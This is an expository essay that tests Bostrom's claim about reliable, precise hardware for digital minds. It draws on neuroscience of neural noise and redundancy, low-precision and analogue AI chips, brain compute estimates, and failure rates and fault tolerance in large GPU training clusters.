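The ceiling on the error rate is about 15 per cent for gates with two inputs and 21 per cent for gates with three. For a unit with 5,000 inputs, about as many as Bostrom's estimate of synapses per neuron, it is over 49 per cent. Reliable computation is impossible above these ceilings and may also be impossible somewhat below them. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* (Evans and Pippenger, 1998) gives an exact limit of about 8.9 per cent for circuits of two-input NAND gates in which each gate's output goes to at most one other gate. Still, the general result suggests that cells with thousands of inputs are a sensible way to build with noisy material. At an error rate of 10 per cent, the minimum extra depth is about 68 per cent for three-input gates but only 5 or 6 per cent for units with 5,000 inputs.

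The number of gates matters more for Bostrom's claim than the depth. Pippenger (1985), in *On Networks of Noisy Gates*, showed that for many functions, in a certain sense almost all of them, noise raises the number of gates by no more than a constant factor, however large the problem. Earlier work had established that the factor never has to grow faster than the logarithm of the size. Some functions need that much, including parity (whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s), because a mistake about any single bit reverses the answer. Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis proved parity's need for this much redundancy in *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks* (1990), after concluding that a published proof from 1977 appeared to be wrong. Even then the growth is slow, since going from a thousand inputs to a million only doubles the logarithm. Vision is also less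 sensitive to single errors than parity, as one misread receptor seldom changes what an animal sees.

These theorems show that a larger or smarter brain need not devote an ever greater share of its cells to countering noise, at least for most functions and for noise that is independent from cell to cell. They don't determine the constant factor, however, and a factor of a thousand would still be a large burden.

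Repetition is also a wasteful kind of redundancy. Sending each of four data bits three times adds eight bits, while Hamming's code adds only three. Brains may have something similar to Hamming's code. Whitehouse, Zenginoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction and biological error correction*, point to grid cells, which are neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves. Different groups of these cells have different spacings. In a toy version, three groups that repeat every 3, 5 and 7 steps could together label 105 positions. If the animal uses only 15 of those, an error in any one group produces a combination that matches no position in use, so the circuit can detect the error. Whitehouse and colleagues cite theoretical work in which a code of this general type keeps an animal's estimate of its position accurate despite noisy cells. They contribute an analogy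 with quantum computers, supported by simulations of simplified populations, but they haven't measured how much of a brain's redundancy takes this form.

### Shared noise in the visual cortex

In a common type of experiment, a monkey watches moving dots and reports their direction while an electrode records from a neuron in its visual cortex. *How the Brain Might Work* (Pitkow and Angelaki, 2017) reports that in many such experiments, averaging a handful of neurons often gave answers as good as the monkey's, or better. This is surprising because the monkey has a great many neurons to average, yet it does no better than a handful of them.

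An early answer was that neurons share some of their noise, which averaging cannot remove. In *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance* (1994), Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome recorded from pairs of neighbouring neurons in a motion-sensitive part of the monkey cortex while repeatedly showing the same stimulus. The average noise correlation was 0.12, so each neuron's variation accounted for only about 1.4 per cent of the other's. By the averaging formula, even this weak correlation limits a pool of any size to the equivalent of about eight independent neurons, and a hundred neurons nearly reach that limit.

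The formula applies to a plain average of the neurons' spike counts, but a brain may combine them more effectively. Suppose one neuron fires most for leftward motion and another for rightward motion. If a surge of arousal makes both fire more, subtracting one count from the other removes the surge and keeps the evidence about direction. Positive correlation between the two neurons helps in this case.

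Moreno-Bote and colleagues worked out which shared noise does the damage in *Information-limiting correlations* (2014). Only fluctuations that look exactly like a change in the stimulus put a ceiling on what a reader can learn. If the light reaching the eye happens to suggest an edge tilted one degree too far, every cortical cell downstream receives the same misleading evidence, and no way of combining the cells can expose it. In the simplest case, the variance of the best estimate is

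v/N + g,

where v comes from each neuron's private noise and g from the misleading part that they share. Let one neuron's private noise produce a typical error of 10 degrees and the shared part an error of 1 degree. A hundred neurons then give an error of 1.4 degrees, and a million can't improve on 1 degree. The harmful part is also very hard to find by recording from pairs, because in this example it would produce a correlation of only 0.01 between any two neurons. A measured correlation of 0.12 might therefore consist almost entirely of harmless fluctuations, or might not.

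Pitkow and Angelaki explain that harmful noise can arise without any fault in cortical cells, either because a limited number of signals from the sense organs spreads over many more neurons or because an earlier stage loses information. The resulting populations are redundant in a strict sense, because decoding either of two populations, or averaging both, gives the same information. Noise does not require this redundancy, since the extra cells do nothing to reduce it. When they wrote, it was unresolved how much of the measured correlation comes from the senses and how much from signals that travel back from later brain areas.

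Looking for the ceiling directly requires recording from large populations at once. For *Fundamental bounds on the fidelity of sensory cortical coding* (2020), Rumyantsev and colleagues built a microscope with sixteen laser beams to follow neurons across the primary visual cortex of mice while the animals saw striped patterns in two orientations. Shared noise limited how well a decoder could tell the patterns apart in populations of 800 to 1,300 neurons. The largest shared fluctuations did not contribute to this limit, because they changed the activity in directions unrelated to the difference between the patterns. About 90 per cent of the noise was of this sort. The fluctuations that did set the limit were around ten times smaller, and their size fitted others' measurements of the sharpness of mouse vision.

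For *High-precision coding in visual cortex* (2021), Stringer and colleagues recorded from up to 50,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex and used a decoder to judge small differences in orientation. It could detect a difference of about 0.35 degrees, while published behavioural tests of mice had found thresholds almost a hundred times coarser. The researchers concluded that the animals are limited by how later brain areas use the information, not by noise in the visual cortex.

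The two experiments don't strictly contradict each other. Both are compatible with some ceiling on precision in visual cortex, and distinguishing two very different patterns is a different task from distinguishing many similar ones. Decoders also need a lot of data to find good weights for thousands of cells, so part of an apparent ceiling may come from the analysis. But the results conflict on whether noise in sensory cortex limits the animal's performance, which is the question that matters here. The later result seems harder to explain away, because a decoder can't extract precision that the recorded activity doesn't contain.

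If the noise in each neuron is independent, the error falls with the square root of the number of neurons, so precision a hundred times coarser needs only one ten-thousandth as many. Matching the mice's behaviour would therefore take about five neurons instead of 50,000. This estimate is crude, because five neurons couldn't cover every orientation evenly, but it agrees with the monkey experiments in which a handful of cells did as well as the animal. If brains had so many neurons because of noise, one would expect animals to see much better than they do.

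### What else the extra neurons could be for

Bostrom is probably right that noise makes brains use several neurons where one perfect neuron would do, but a quick decision about one feature may take tens or hundreds. Most of the apparent redundancy in experiments could have causes other than noise, and nobody has measured how much each cause contributes.

One is that the experimenter tests only a single variable. The 50,000 neurons that encode the tilt of a grating also have to encode where things are, how fine their detail is and how they move. Pitkow and Angelaki stress that individual neurons respond to many features at once, and that simple laboratory tasks conceal this. They also estimate that, before any allowance for noise, it would take about 10,000 neurons, or a hundred per variable, to represent a hundred variables, each with a precision of a tenth of its range, along with the direct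 dependences among a tenth of the possible pairs. Someone who tested one variable at a time would wrongly infer a hundredfold surplus of neurons.

Neurons can also die, so a brain would need spares even if its living neurons were noiseless. Computing clusters keep extra copies of data in case some are lost, although their arithmetic is almost free of noise. Spreading information over many neurons protects against both noise and cell death, so the same neurons may serve both purposes, and dividing them between the two would be arbitrary.

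Neurons may be noisy partly because this saves energy. A small neuron has few ion channels, so it uses little energy but is noisy. Yu and Liu (2013), in *The Optimal Size of Stochastic Hodgkin-Huxley Neuronal Systems for Maximal Energy Efficiency*, simulated neurons that had to detect brief pulses. Very small neurons wasted energy on spikes that no pulse had caused, and very large ones used too much energy on each spike. A single neuron was most efficient with about 180 square micrometres of membrane. A group was most efficient at a particular combination of the number of neurons and the number of channels in each, so a few less noisy neurons can

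 be as reliable as many noisy ones.

*Energy-efficient population coding constrains network size of a neuronal array system* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes a related model in which the energy spent per bit was lowest with 15 to 25 neurons when the noise was strong. That range depends heavily on the assumption that the receiving neuron fires only if at least ten inputs arrive together. In strong noise each sender responds about half the time, so twenty senders supply ten inputs on average. Still, if the models are right about the trade-off, noise and redundancy occur together because the combination saves energy, more than because noise forces redundancy on a brain.

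Learning is the remaining candidate explanation for the brain's redundancy. Artificial networks run on chips that almost never make an arithmetic error, yet engineers can often delete more than half of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy. Training a network of that smaller size from scratch tends to work less well. Extra units seem to help because they give the learning process more starting points for finding a good solution, and many become dispensable once it has found one. If brains learn in a similar way, they would have surplus neurons and synapses even with perfect parts.

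## Would reliable, precise parts make a digital mind more efficient?

If a brain uses a hundred noisy neurons where one perfect neuron would do, better parts could cut the resources needed by far more than a factor of a hundred, because connections use most of those resources. If each neuron in one pool of a hundred takes input from twenty neurons in another, the link between the pools requires 2,000 synapses. Two perfect elements would need a single connection. They would also be faster, since a noisy pool needs time to collect enough spikes, while a precise element can pass on its value in one step. Bostrom's own wording is more modest, but this is the best argument for his first claim.

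Whether a machine can achieve this saving depends on the resources a precise element requires and how much precision is needed for thinking. Averaging is an inefficient way to gain precision, because halving the error takes four times as many neurons even when the noise is independent. A digital circuit halves its rounding error by adding one bit to each number. The circuitry for multiplying grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so going from 8 bits to 18 makes a multiplier about five times larger. Gaining the same ten bits by averaging would take about a million times as many neurons.

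At low precision, neurons can be more efficient than digital hardware, because a neuron's membrane adds up its inputs with almost no extra parts, whereas a digital adder needs more. Bostrom's argument is therefore strong for a mind that needs accuracy to six decimal places, but weaker for one that can work with rough quantities. It also gives little reason to expect a faithful upload to be more efficient, since the upload would copy the brain's redundant neurons too. Merging them would require first knowing which ones were redundant.

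### What precision costs a brain

More release sites and larger currents would make a brain's connections less noisy, but both use energy. In *Energy-Efficient Neuronal Computation via Quantal Synaptic Failures*, Levy and Baxter (2002) argued that random failures at synapses are part of an efficient compromise between processing information and saving energy.

A neuron may receive about a thousand inputs, but at any moment it either fires or doesn't. Rusakov, Savtchenko and Latham (2020) argue in *Noisy Synaptic Conductance* that a neuron therefore receives about a thousand times as much information as it can send on. Since it has to discard nearly all of that information, they conclude that delivering every input faithfully would be wasteful.

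An invented example shows how little the failures may reduce accuracy. Suppose a neuron has to tell whether 100 or 150 of its inputs have just fired. If every synapse releases a vesicle, it never errs. If each releases with probability 0.5, the neuron receives about 50 or 75 vesicles, give or take five or six. With a threshold about halfway between, it errs a little over 1 per cent of the time and uses half as much transmitter. At a release probability of 0.2, it errs about 13 per cent of the time. Raising the release probability therefore improves accuracy much less once it is already high.

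Rusakov and colleagues report that in more careful models, the release probability that yields the most information per release lies between 0.2 and 0.8, which is also the range that experimenters find. A theory could easily match a range that wide, though. The connection from the retina to the thalamus provides a stricter test, because there the theory has to predict a particular size of current. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* reports that larger currents would have carried more information, but that currents either larger or smaller than the natural ones carried less information per unit of energy.

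The same trade-off appears in models of whole networks. In *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma*, networks that learned a task with unreliable synapses spent most of their energy on a small set of important connections. Suppressing shared noise, which averaging can't remove, also takes a lot of energy. In *Shared input and recurrency in neural networks for metabolically efficient information transmission*, Barta and Kostal (2024) simulated 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory neurons with common inputs. Feedback from the inhibitory neurons made the others vary more independently, but the network then needed more input, and more energy, to reach a given level of activity. When the neurons shared a lot of input, some feedback increased the information transmitted per unit of energy, but feedback beyond an optimal strength reduced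 it.

Experiments on mice suggest that a cortex can change its position on this trade-off. In *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022) restricted the food of male mice for two to three weeks until they weighed 15 per cent less, then let them eat their fill before each recording so that hunger would not confuse the results. Excitatory currents in neurons of the visual cortex were 29 per cent smaller than in well-fed mice, and so was the energy needed to pump the ions back out. Imaging of ATP, the molecule that supplies a cell's energy, confirmed that the cortex used less of it. If excitatory currents take up 57 per cent of the energy for electrical signalling, as the paper estimates from earlier work, the mice saved about a sixth of that energy.

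The neurons went on firing as often as before because their resting voltage had moved 6 or 7 millivolts closer to the threshold and their membranes had become more resistant to current, so a small current changed the voltage more. But random fluctuations could now also push the voltage over the threshold more easily. A neuron that should have fired mainly for edges of one tilt also fired for other tilts, and the range to which it responded broadened by 32 per cent. The mice became worse at fine visual discrimination. Extra leptin, a hormone that fat tissue secretes, restored the neurons' precision, which suggests that a signal about the body's reserves controls the change. The synapses released transmitter as reliably as before, so the neurons saved energy in a different way from the one Levy and Baxter described, though both ways reduce precision.

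The effect may not extend to female mice. In *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction* (Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues, 2024), females lost the same 15 per cent of their weight, but their energy use in visual cortex fell by only 12 per cent and their neurons' selectivity for tilt by 13 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant. The figures for males were 24 and 27 per cent, but the group had already published most of the male data, so this is not a new replication. Leptin fell by 72 per cent in males and by a non-significant 28 per cent in females. Padamsey and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed a smaller effect in females.

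If some of a brain's noise results from its limited energy supply, a digital mind could avoid that noise by using more energy. This would be a real advantage, since a data centre can draw megawatts while an animal has to find its food. But the advantage would come from having more energy, and Bostrom's claim was about efficiency.

### Is the noise good for anything?

Another objection to Bostrom is that noise helps brains, so a machine without it would lose something. The best-known mechanism is stochastic resonance, in which noise sometimes pushes a neuron over its firing threshold when the signal alone is too weak. Rusakov and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated hippocampal neuron with fifty unreliable synapses. It hardly ever fired when every release of neurotransmitter had the same effect, but fired fairly dependably when the effect varied by 5 per cent. It fired even more dependably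 when they removed that variation and made the cell more excitable instead.

The reason is visible in their formula for the information that one neuron's firing gives about another's. Let p be the chance that the sending neuron fires in a short interval and q the chance that the receiving neuron then fires as well. If it never fires otherwise, the information in bits is

I = h(pq) − p h(q), with h(z) = −z log₂ z − (1 − z) log₂(1 − z).

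If p = ½ and the input falls 10 per cent short of the threshold, then without noise q is 0 and no information gets through. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the threshold raises q to 0.16, which gives 0.08 bits. Lowering the threshold so that the input exceeds it by the same margin lets the neuron transmit 0.67 bits with the noise and a full bit without it. In this example, noise compensates poorly for a badly placed threshold and does harm once the threshold is right.

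Real neurons may never get their thresholds quite right, because learning keeps changing both the synapses and the excitability of the cells. Rusakov and colleagues therefore allow that noise may be sensible insurance for a brain. Noise also makes a neuron's response rise more gradually as its input grows, which lets the neuron distinguish a wider range of inputs. Adjusting the threshold cannot do that. *Information transmission efficiency in neuronal communication systems* (Paprocki, Szczepanski and Kolbuk, 2013), a conference abstract on simulated networks, reports that synaptic failures made transmission up to twice as efficient, especially when thresholds were low. Stochastic resonance helps in the opposite case, when thresholds are high. The failures probably helped because a neuron with a low threshold fires in response to almost any input, and failures reduce the input it receives.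 Raising the threshold might bring the same benefit.

In some proposals, noise does more than rescue weak signals; it also conveys uncertainty. A brain can't be certain that its synapses have the right strengths, and one theory holds that the less certain a synapse's strength is, the more its signals vary. The rest of the brain could then use this variability to judge how far to trust a conclusion. The pattern of variability in real synapses fits this theory, but it also fits the theory that synapses vary because reliability takes energy. *Signatures of Bayesian inference emerge from energy-efficient synapses* describes an artificial network trained to classify correctly, with a penalty for the energy needed to keep its synapses reliable. Its synapses developed the same pattern, with variability that depended on how often an input was active and how fast the synapse learned. The paper also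 finds a mathematical link between the two theories, so both could be true. But there is no evidence yet that any later part of the brain uses the variability as a measure of confidence.

Noise might also help an animal learn by making it try new things, as a young songbird does, or make its behavior harder for an opponent to predict. In the network models of *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma*, protecting the few synapses that had become reliable helped the network learn new tasks without losing old ones. The benefit came from having a record of which synapses mattered, which a program could store as ordinary numbers.

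Much the same reply works for the other proposals. If randomness helps somewhere, a program can generate random numbers and add them there, in whatever amount is best. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, an investigation for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, points out that adding noise to a system is generally easy and limiting it is hard. A digital mind on quiet hardware can therefore get any benefit that noisy hardware would have given it, though it must use energy to generate the random numbers.

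### Rough numbers in AI

AI developers have reliable, precise chips, but for about a decade they have been using less and less of that precision. Scientific programs commonly store a number in 64 bits. Developers used to train neural networks with 32-bit numbers, then mostly with 16-bit ones, and the newest hardware computes with 8 bits or even 4, which can distinguish at most sixteen values.

NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, has eight available sizes, 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each positive or negative. To cover a wider range, every block of sixteen numbers shares an 8-bit multiplier. If the largest weight in a block is 0.12, the multiplier is about 0.02 and the available sizes become 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.12. A weight of 0.047 is then rounded to 0.04, an error of 15 per cent. Including the multipliers, each number takes 4.5 bits.

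Errors of that size would ruin an engineering calculation. A neural network tolerates them partly because each unit adds up thousands of terms. If the rounding errors are independent, most of them cancel, and four thousand add up to only about sixty times a typical one. The terms themselves have mixed signs and partly cancel too, so the sum has about the same relative error as a single term. Many different settings of the weights also produce nearly the same results, as one would expect given that engineers can delete half the weights in these networks.

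Training is harder than running a finished model because it involves many tiny adjustments. An adjustment of 0.0001 to a weight stored as 0.04 would be lost to rounding every time, so the weight would never change. Developers therefore keep a second copy of the weights in high precision, where small changes can accumulate, and use rounded values for most of the arithmetic. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) adds other measures, including randomly rounding gradients, the numbers that determine which way to adjust each weight, up or down. A value of 2.2, which lies between the available values 2 and 3, becomes 3 one time in five and 2 otherwise, so the result is right on average. Ordinary rounding would make it 2 every time, and such errors could push training steadily in one direction.

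With these measures, and with a minority of sensitive layers left in 16 bits, NVIDIA trained a model of 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It scored 62.58 per cent on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62 per cent for the same model trained in 8 bits, though it did slightly worse on some coding tests. In 2026 NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Super, a model ten times as large trained in the same format. Training in 8 bits was itself a recent way to save computation. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported at the end of 2024 that doing most of the arithmetic for its V3 model in 8 bits changed the training error by less than a quarter of a per cent.

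Using fewer bits per number saves time and memory. NVIDIA's current chips do 4-bit arithmetic two to three times as fast as 8-bit. The larger of the two open models that OpenAI released in August 2025 has 117 billion weights, most of them stored in about 4 bits each. It fits on one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, but would need three if its weights were stored in 16 bits.

Precision can only be lowered so far. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) found that rounding a trained model's weights does more damage the more data the model has learned from. A heavily trained network seems to use its weights more fully, which leaves less room for rounding error. Still, industry practice counts against the "high-precision" part of Bostrom's phrase about "reliable high-precision" elements. Developers could easily use high precision, but they prefer to run more operations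 at low precision.

Chips that use low-precision numbers can still be reliable. Coarse rounding differs from random noise, even if both put a number off by 15 per cent. If the chip repeats the same operations in the same order, it rounds 0.047 to 0.04 each time, and training can adjust the other weights to compensate. The rounding error also has a known maximum. Random hardware errors differ on every run, so a network can at best learn to be robust against them in general, and a flipped bit can produce an error of almost any size. NVIDIA's recipe does include random rounding, but the program controls it and applies it only to the gradients.

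### Chips that accept noise

Some engineers would also give up reliability to save energy. In an analogue AI chip, each weight is the conductance of a tiny device. Applying a voltage to the device produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance. Currents that meet on a wire add up, so the chip computes the unit's weighted sum where the weights are stored. A digital chip has to fetch every weight from memory first, which often takes more energy than the arithmetic.

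The drawback is noise. The devices don't take exactly the intended conductance, they drift afterwards, and each reading differs a little. Designs therefore tend to need redundancy again. In *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (2023), Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM ran a speech network with 45 million weights on more than 140 million such devices, about three per weight. Some of the extra devices are needed to represent negative weights, because a conductance can't be negative, but the extra devices also make each weight more precise.

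Language models ordinarily perform poorly on analogue hardware. In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel and colleagues (2025) trained two small ones further while adding random noise to the weights. Under simulated analogue noise, the retrained models performed about as well as models with 4-bit weights and 8-bit inputs on a digital chip. This is good evidence that a language model can learn to tolerate noise. It is weaker evidence that analogue hardware would save energy, because a digital chip already uses little energy at that precision, and an analogue chip has to convert its currents back into digital numbers, which takes more energy with every added bit of precision.

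Probabilistic chips go further and use noise to generate random numbers. Some AI programs need huge quantities of these, for instance to generate an image by repeatedly sampling from probabilities. A digital chip computes each one by arithmetic. The startup Extropic proposes transistor circuits that heat flips randomly between 0 and 1, with an adjustable chance of landing on 1. *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (Jelinčič et al., 2025) estimates that a machine built from these circuits could match a graphics processor on a simple image benchmark with about a ten-thousandth of the energy. Nobody had built such a machine at that scale, and the benchmark consists of tiny pictures of clothing. Large language models mostly compute weighted sums and need only about one random number per token, so they would gain little from these circuits unless somebody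 redesigned them to rely on random sampling.

### How much computing would match a brain?

Noise also affects estimates of how powerful a computer must be to do what a brain does. Carlsmith assumes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes a second. He allows one arithmetic operation per spike at the low end and a hundred at the high end, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He thinks 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed at less than 10 per cent. Bostrom's 1998 estimate was higher, largely because he assumed a firing rate that Carlsmith considers too high.

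Because brains are noisy, these operations need less computation. Computing a neuron's voltage to ten digits would be pointless if random fluctuations blur all but the first two. Carlsmith cites one estimate of 6 or 7 bits for the useful resolution of that voltage, and another of at least 4.7 bits for the strength of a synapse. He guesses that 8-bit operations would be enough. He also allows little or nothing for imitating the randomness of neurotransmitter release, since drawing a random number from a simple distribution takes little computation and many models of neural networks leave the randomness out. Erik De Schutter, a neuroscientist he consulted, thought it an open question whether brains manipulate this randomness in more complicated ways.

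Eliminating redundancy could lower the total much further. Recordings of local networks with thousands of neurons suggest that their joint activity follows only about ten independent variables. If the redundancy protects against noise, a machine could compute those variables directly instead of simulating every neuron. Carlsmith says this might greatly reduce the required budget and that he would investigate it first if he had more time, but he does not estimate the reduction. The ratio of thousands to ten may overstate the saving, because recordings made during simple laboratory tasks miss much of what the same neurons can represent.

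Carlsmith uses a real chip to show that counting small parts can greatly overstate what a system computes. The V100, a graphics processor from 2017, has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks some 10⁹ times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip and counted one operation per transistor per tick would get 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, but it performs about 10¹⁴, or 200,000 times fewer. The example also shows that a machine made of almost perfectly reliable parts can need an enormous number of them for each useful result, so the large number of neurons behind a simple judgement is poor evidence that noise is the reason.

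Energy use gives a rough check on whether reliable parts have made machines more efficient overall. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI processor, performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second on some 700 watts. At Carlsmith's middle figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second, matching a brain would take about 350 watts for arithmetic alone, while the brain uses 20 in total. Storing 10¹⁴ synaptic strengths at one byte each would also take 100 terabytes, the memory of more than a thousand such processors. The machine would be more efficient than the brain if redundancy made the true requirement a hundred times lower, but nobody knows whether it does.

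### Mortal hardware

The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton thinks digital hardware is worth its energy for a different reason, which he gives in the abstract of his talk *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* Digital computers need a lot of energy and precise manufacture, but in return any of them can run exactly the same model. The alternative is low-power analogue hardware that learns to exploit its own peculiarities, as a brain does. No two such machines would be alike, so the weights of one would be useless in another. Hinton calls this kind of computation mortal because the knowledge dies with the hardware. A younger machine could learn to imitate an older one's outputs, but Hinton describes this kind of education as slow and painful.

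Digital copies can share what they learn much more directly. Thousands of identical models can each train on different data and then average the changes to their weights. This works because a given weight does the same job in every copy. The weights of two analogue machines that had each adapted to their own flaws would not correspond in this way, and averaging them might well produce something worse than either machine. Hinton attributes the breadth of chatbots' knowledge to this kind of sharing, and says that they can learn thousands of times more than any one person. He also says that backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust each weight, scales much better than any learning procedure yet found for analogue hardware.

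Hinton's contrast connects reliable parts with copying, which Bostrom counts as a software advantage. Software can be separate from hardware only if every chip restores its bits well enough to give the same results. This takes energy and does little for any single calculation in a neural network, which could have tolerated some error. The energy is worth using when there are many copies, or when one model has to outlast the machine it runs on.

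But the choice is less stark than Hinton suggests. The weights in Büchel and colleagues' work exist as a digital file, and an engineer could write them onto any number of analogue chips. Each chip would run a slightly different version of the model, and none would have to learn from scratch. This design would preserve the knowledge without exact copies. It would be less suited to pooling what the chips learned later, unless they learned in digital form.

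## How reliable are the machines that run AI?

The computer systems that train large AI models break down several times a day, even though a single logic gate may work for years without an error. Bostrom's comparison of neurons with transistors leaves out these system-wide failures. AI systems mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), each of which contains tens of billions of transistors and depends on memory, power supplies, cables and cooling. Training a large language model can take tens of thousands of GPUs for weeks, and usually all of them have to work at the same time.

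### When every part has to work

During training, each GPU holds part of the model, processes part of the data, or both. After every step, the GPUs exchange gradients to work out how to adjust the weights. None can continue until the exchange is complete, so if one GPU stops, the rest stop too. If each GPU causes a stoppage once every T hours on average, a job on N GPUs stops once every T/N hours on average.

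*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the training of Meta's language model Llama 3, on up to 16,384 GPUs, was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and that 419 of these interruptions were unexpected. The unexpected ones came every 3.1 hours on average, or once every 5.8 years per GPU. At that rate, a single GPU has a 99.95 per cent chance of getting through a day without an interruption, but all 16,384 would get through the same day only about once in 2,300 days. With 100,000 GPUs, the same rate per GPU would produce an interruption every 30 minutes.

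The figure of 5.8 years covers software, networks and everything else a GPU depends on, as well as the GPU itself, so it doesn't measure a GPU's working life. Faults in the GPUs themselves caused 58.7 per cent of the unexpected interruptions, and confirmed or suspected hardware problems of all kinds caused about 78 per cent. Meta (2025) later put the share due to hardware failures at over 66 per cent. The 78 per cent figure includes suspected faults and unplanned maintenance, which may explain the difference.

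Failure rates also differ a great deal between clusters. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on only 1,024 GPUs. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 newer GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per thousand servers for a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. The table converts these rates to a common scale, assuming eight GPUs per server in the last case.

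| Cluster | Time between interruptions | Years per GPU | Scaled to 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, up to 16,384 GPUs | 3.1 hours | 5.8 | 30 minutes |
| Meta jobs on 1,024 GPUs | 7.9 hours | 0.9 | 5 minutes |
| Lablup, 504 GPUs | 3.2 days | 4.5 | 23 minutes |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.6 hours | 9.5 | 50 minutes |

The four counts cover slightly different events. Lablup's, for example, includes machines that only slowed down. Even so, a tenfold range is too wide to give a single failure rate for AI hardware.

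Salpekar and colleagues report one failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, which they call an estimate in one place and production data in another. For that figure to hold, failures per GPU would have to be two-thirds higher than in the Llama 3 run and nearly three times as high as in Meta's 32,000-GPU job. Failures per GPU may well increase with scale, because a cluster of that size spans several buildings and needs longer network links, but this is a guess.

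### What breaks

Salpekar and colleagues also list the causes of 678 unexpected interruptions in the 32,000-GPU job.

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPU main memory | 155 | 22.9% |
| Devices on a server's internal connections | 122 | 18.0% |
| Timeouts in communication between GPUs | 61 | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU computation | 50 | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% |
| Server maintenance | 42 | 6.2% |
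| Faults in the operating system's core | 39 | 5.8% |
| System reboots | 38 | 5.6% |
| Numerical errors or silent data corruption | 37 | 5.5% |
| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% |
| Solid-state drives | 30 | 4.4% |
| Other or unknown | 20 | 2.9% |

Faulty GPU computation used to be the leading cause, but it fell to fourth after engineers fixed particular problems and became quicker to remove misbehaving GPUs. Memory then became the leading cause. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, found that memory went more than thirty times as long between errors as the rest of the GPU hardware. It analysed two and a half years of records from Delta, a University of Illinois computer with 1,168 GPUs. The least reliable component there was a small auxiliary processor that handles management tasks. The two studies cover different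 mixes of GPUs, and one counts interrupted jobs while the other counts logged errors.

A few bad machines cause a large share of the problems. The 37 numerical errors in the table came from seven of about 4,000 servers. In Lablup's cluster of 63 servers, three accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a job. So the average of 5.8 years per GPU is misleading in the same way as the average error rate for memory in Google's servers.

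Some of these machines had slowed down without failing outright. A slow server delays the others, which wait for it whenever they exchange data, and it may produce no error message. Lablup cites a study of clusters with over 10,000 GPUs in which 59 per cent of large jobs slowed down this way and took about a third longer on average. Another study it cites attributes most slowdowns to uneven division of the work, so faulty hardware is only part of the explanation.

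### Checkpoints and replicas

The standard protection against a crash is the checkpoint, a saved copy of the system's full state. It includes the weights, the running averages that the training method keeps for each weight, and the position in the training data. After a failure, engineers or their software replace the broken machine, load the latest checkpoint onto every GPU and repeat the work done since it was saved.

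This method served Llama 3 well enough. Despite 466 interruptions, the GPUs spent over 90 per cent of the elapsed time on useful training, and the later 32,000-GPU job reached 95 to 97 per cent. If a failure occurs every M minutes and stops the job for R minutes, the useful share of the time is

1 − R/M.

As a system grows, M shrinks because there are more parts to fail, and R increases because a larger system takes longer to restart. Setting up the connections between 16,000 GPUs took 17 seconds, compared with about 200 seconds for 98,000. Salpekar and colleagues put the whole restart at up to 10 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. With a restart that long and a failure every 18 minutes, only 44 per cent of the time remains for training. The actual share is lower, because the formula leaves out the time spent repeating lost work.

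Their solution is to split the cluster into replicas, each training a complete copy of the model on different data. In their test, 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each pooled their gradients after every step, which took about 20 seconds. When a GPU fails, only its replica has to restart, and the other eleven continue. The restarted replica copies the current weights directly from a healthy one while the others compute the next step. It then contributes a gradient of zero and receives the combined result like the others. All twelve apply the same update, so their weights are identical again.

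If the whole system stalls for only 3 of the 10 minutes of recovery and runs on eleven replicas for the other 7, the useful share of each 18-minute cycle is

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18,

or 80 per cent. This is an estimate, since nobody ran the full system for long enough to measure it. In the test, the system stalled for about three minutes when the researchers shut down a replica and for another 100 seconds when it rejoined. The total comes down to about three minutes only with two fixes that they had yet to test at full scale. Without them, the share would be roughly 72 per cent. The benefit also depends on the disputed failure rate. If failures came every 50 minutes, as scaling up the 32,000-GPU job suggests, ordinary checkpoints would already give 80 per cent and replicas about 93.

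Losing a replica now and then does not seem to harm the model. In smaller trials on 256 GPUs, models that repeatedly lost up to three replicas at once during training ended up about as good as those trained without interruption.

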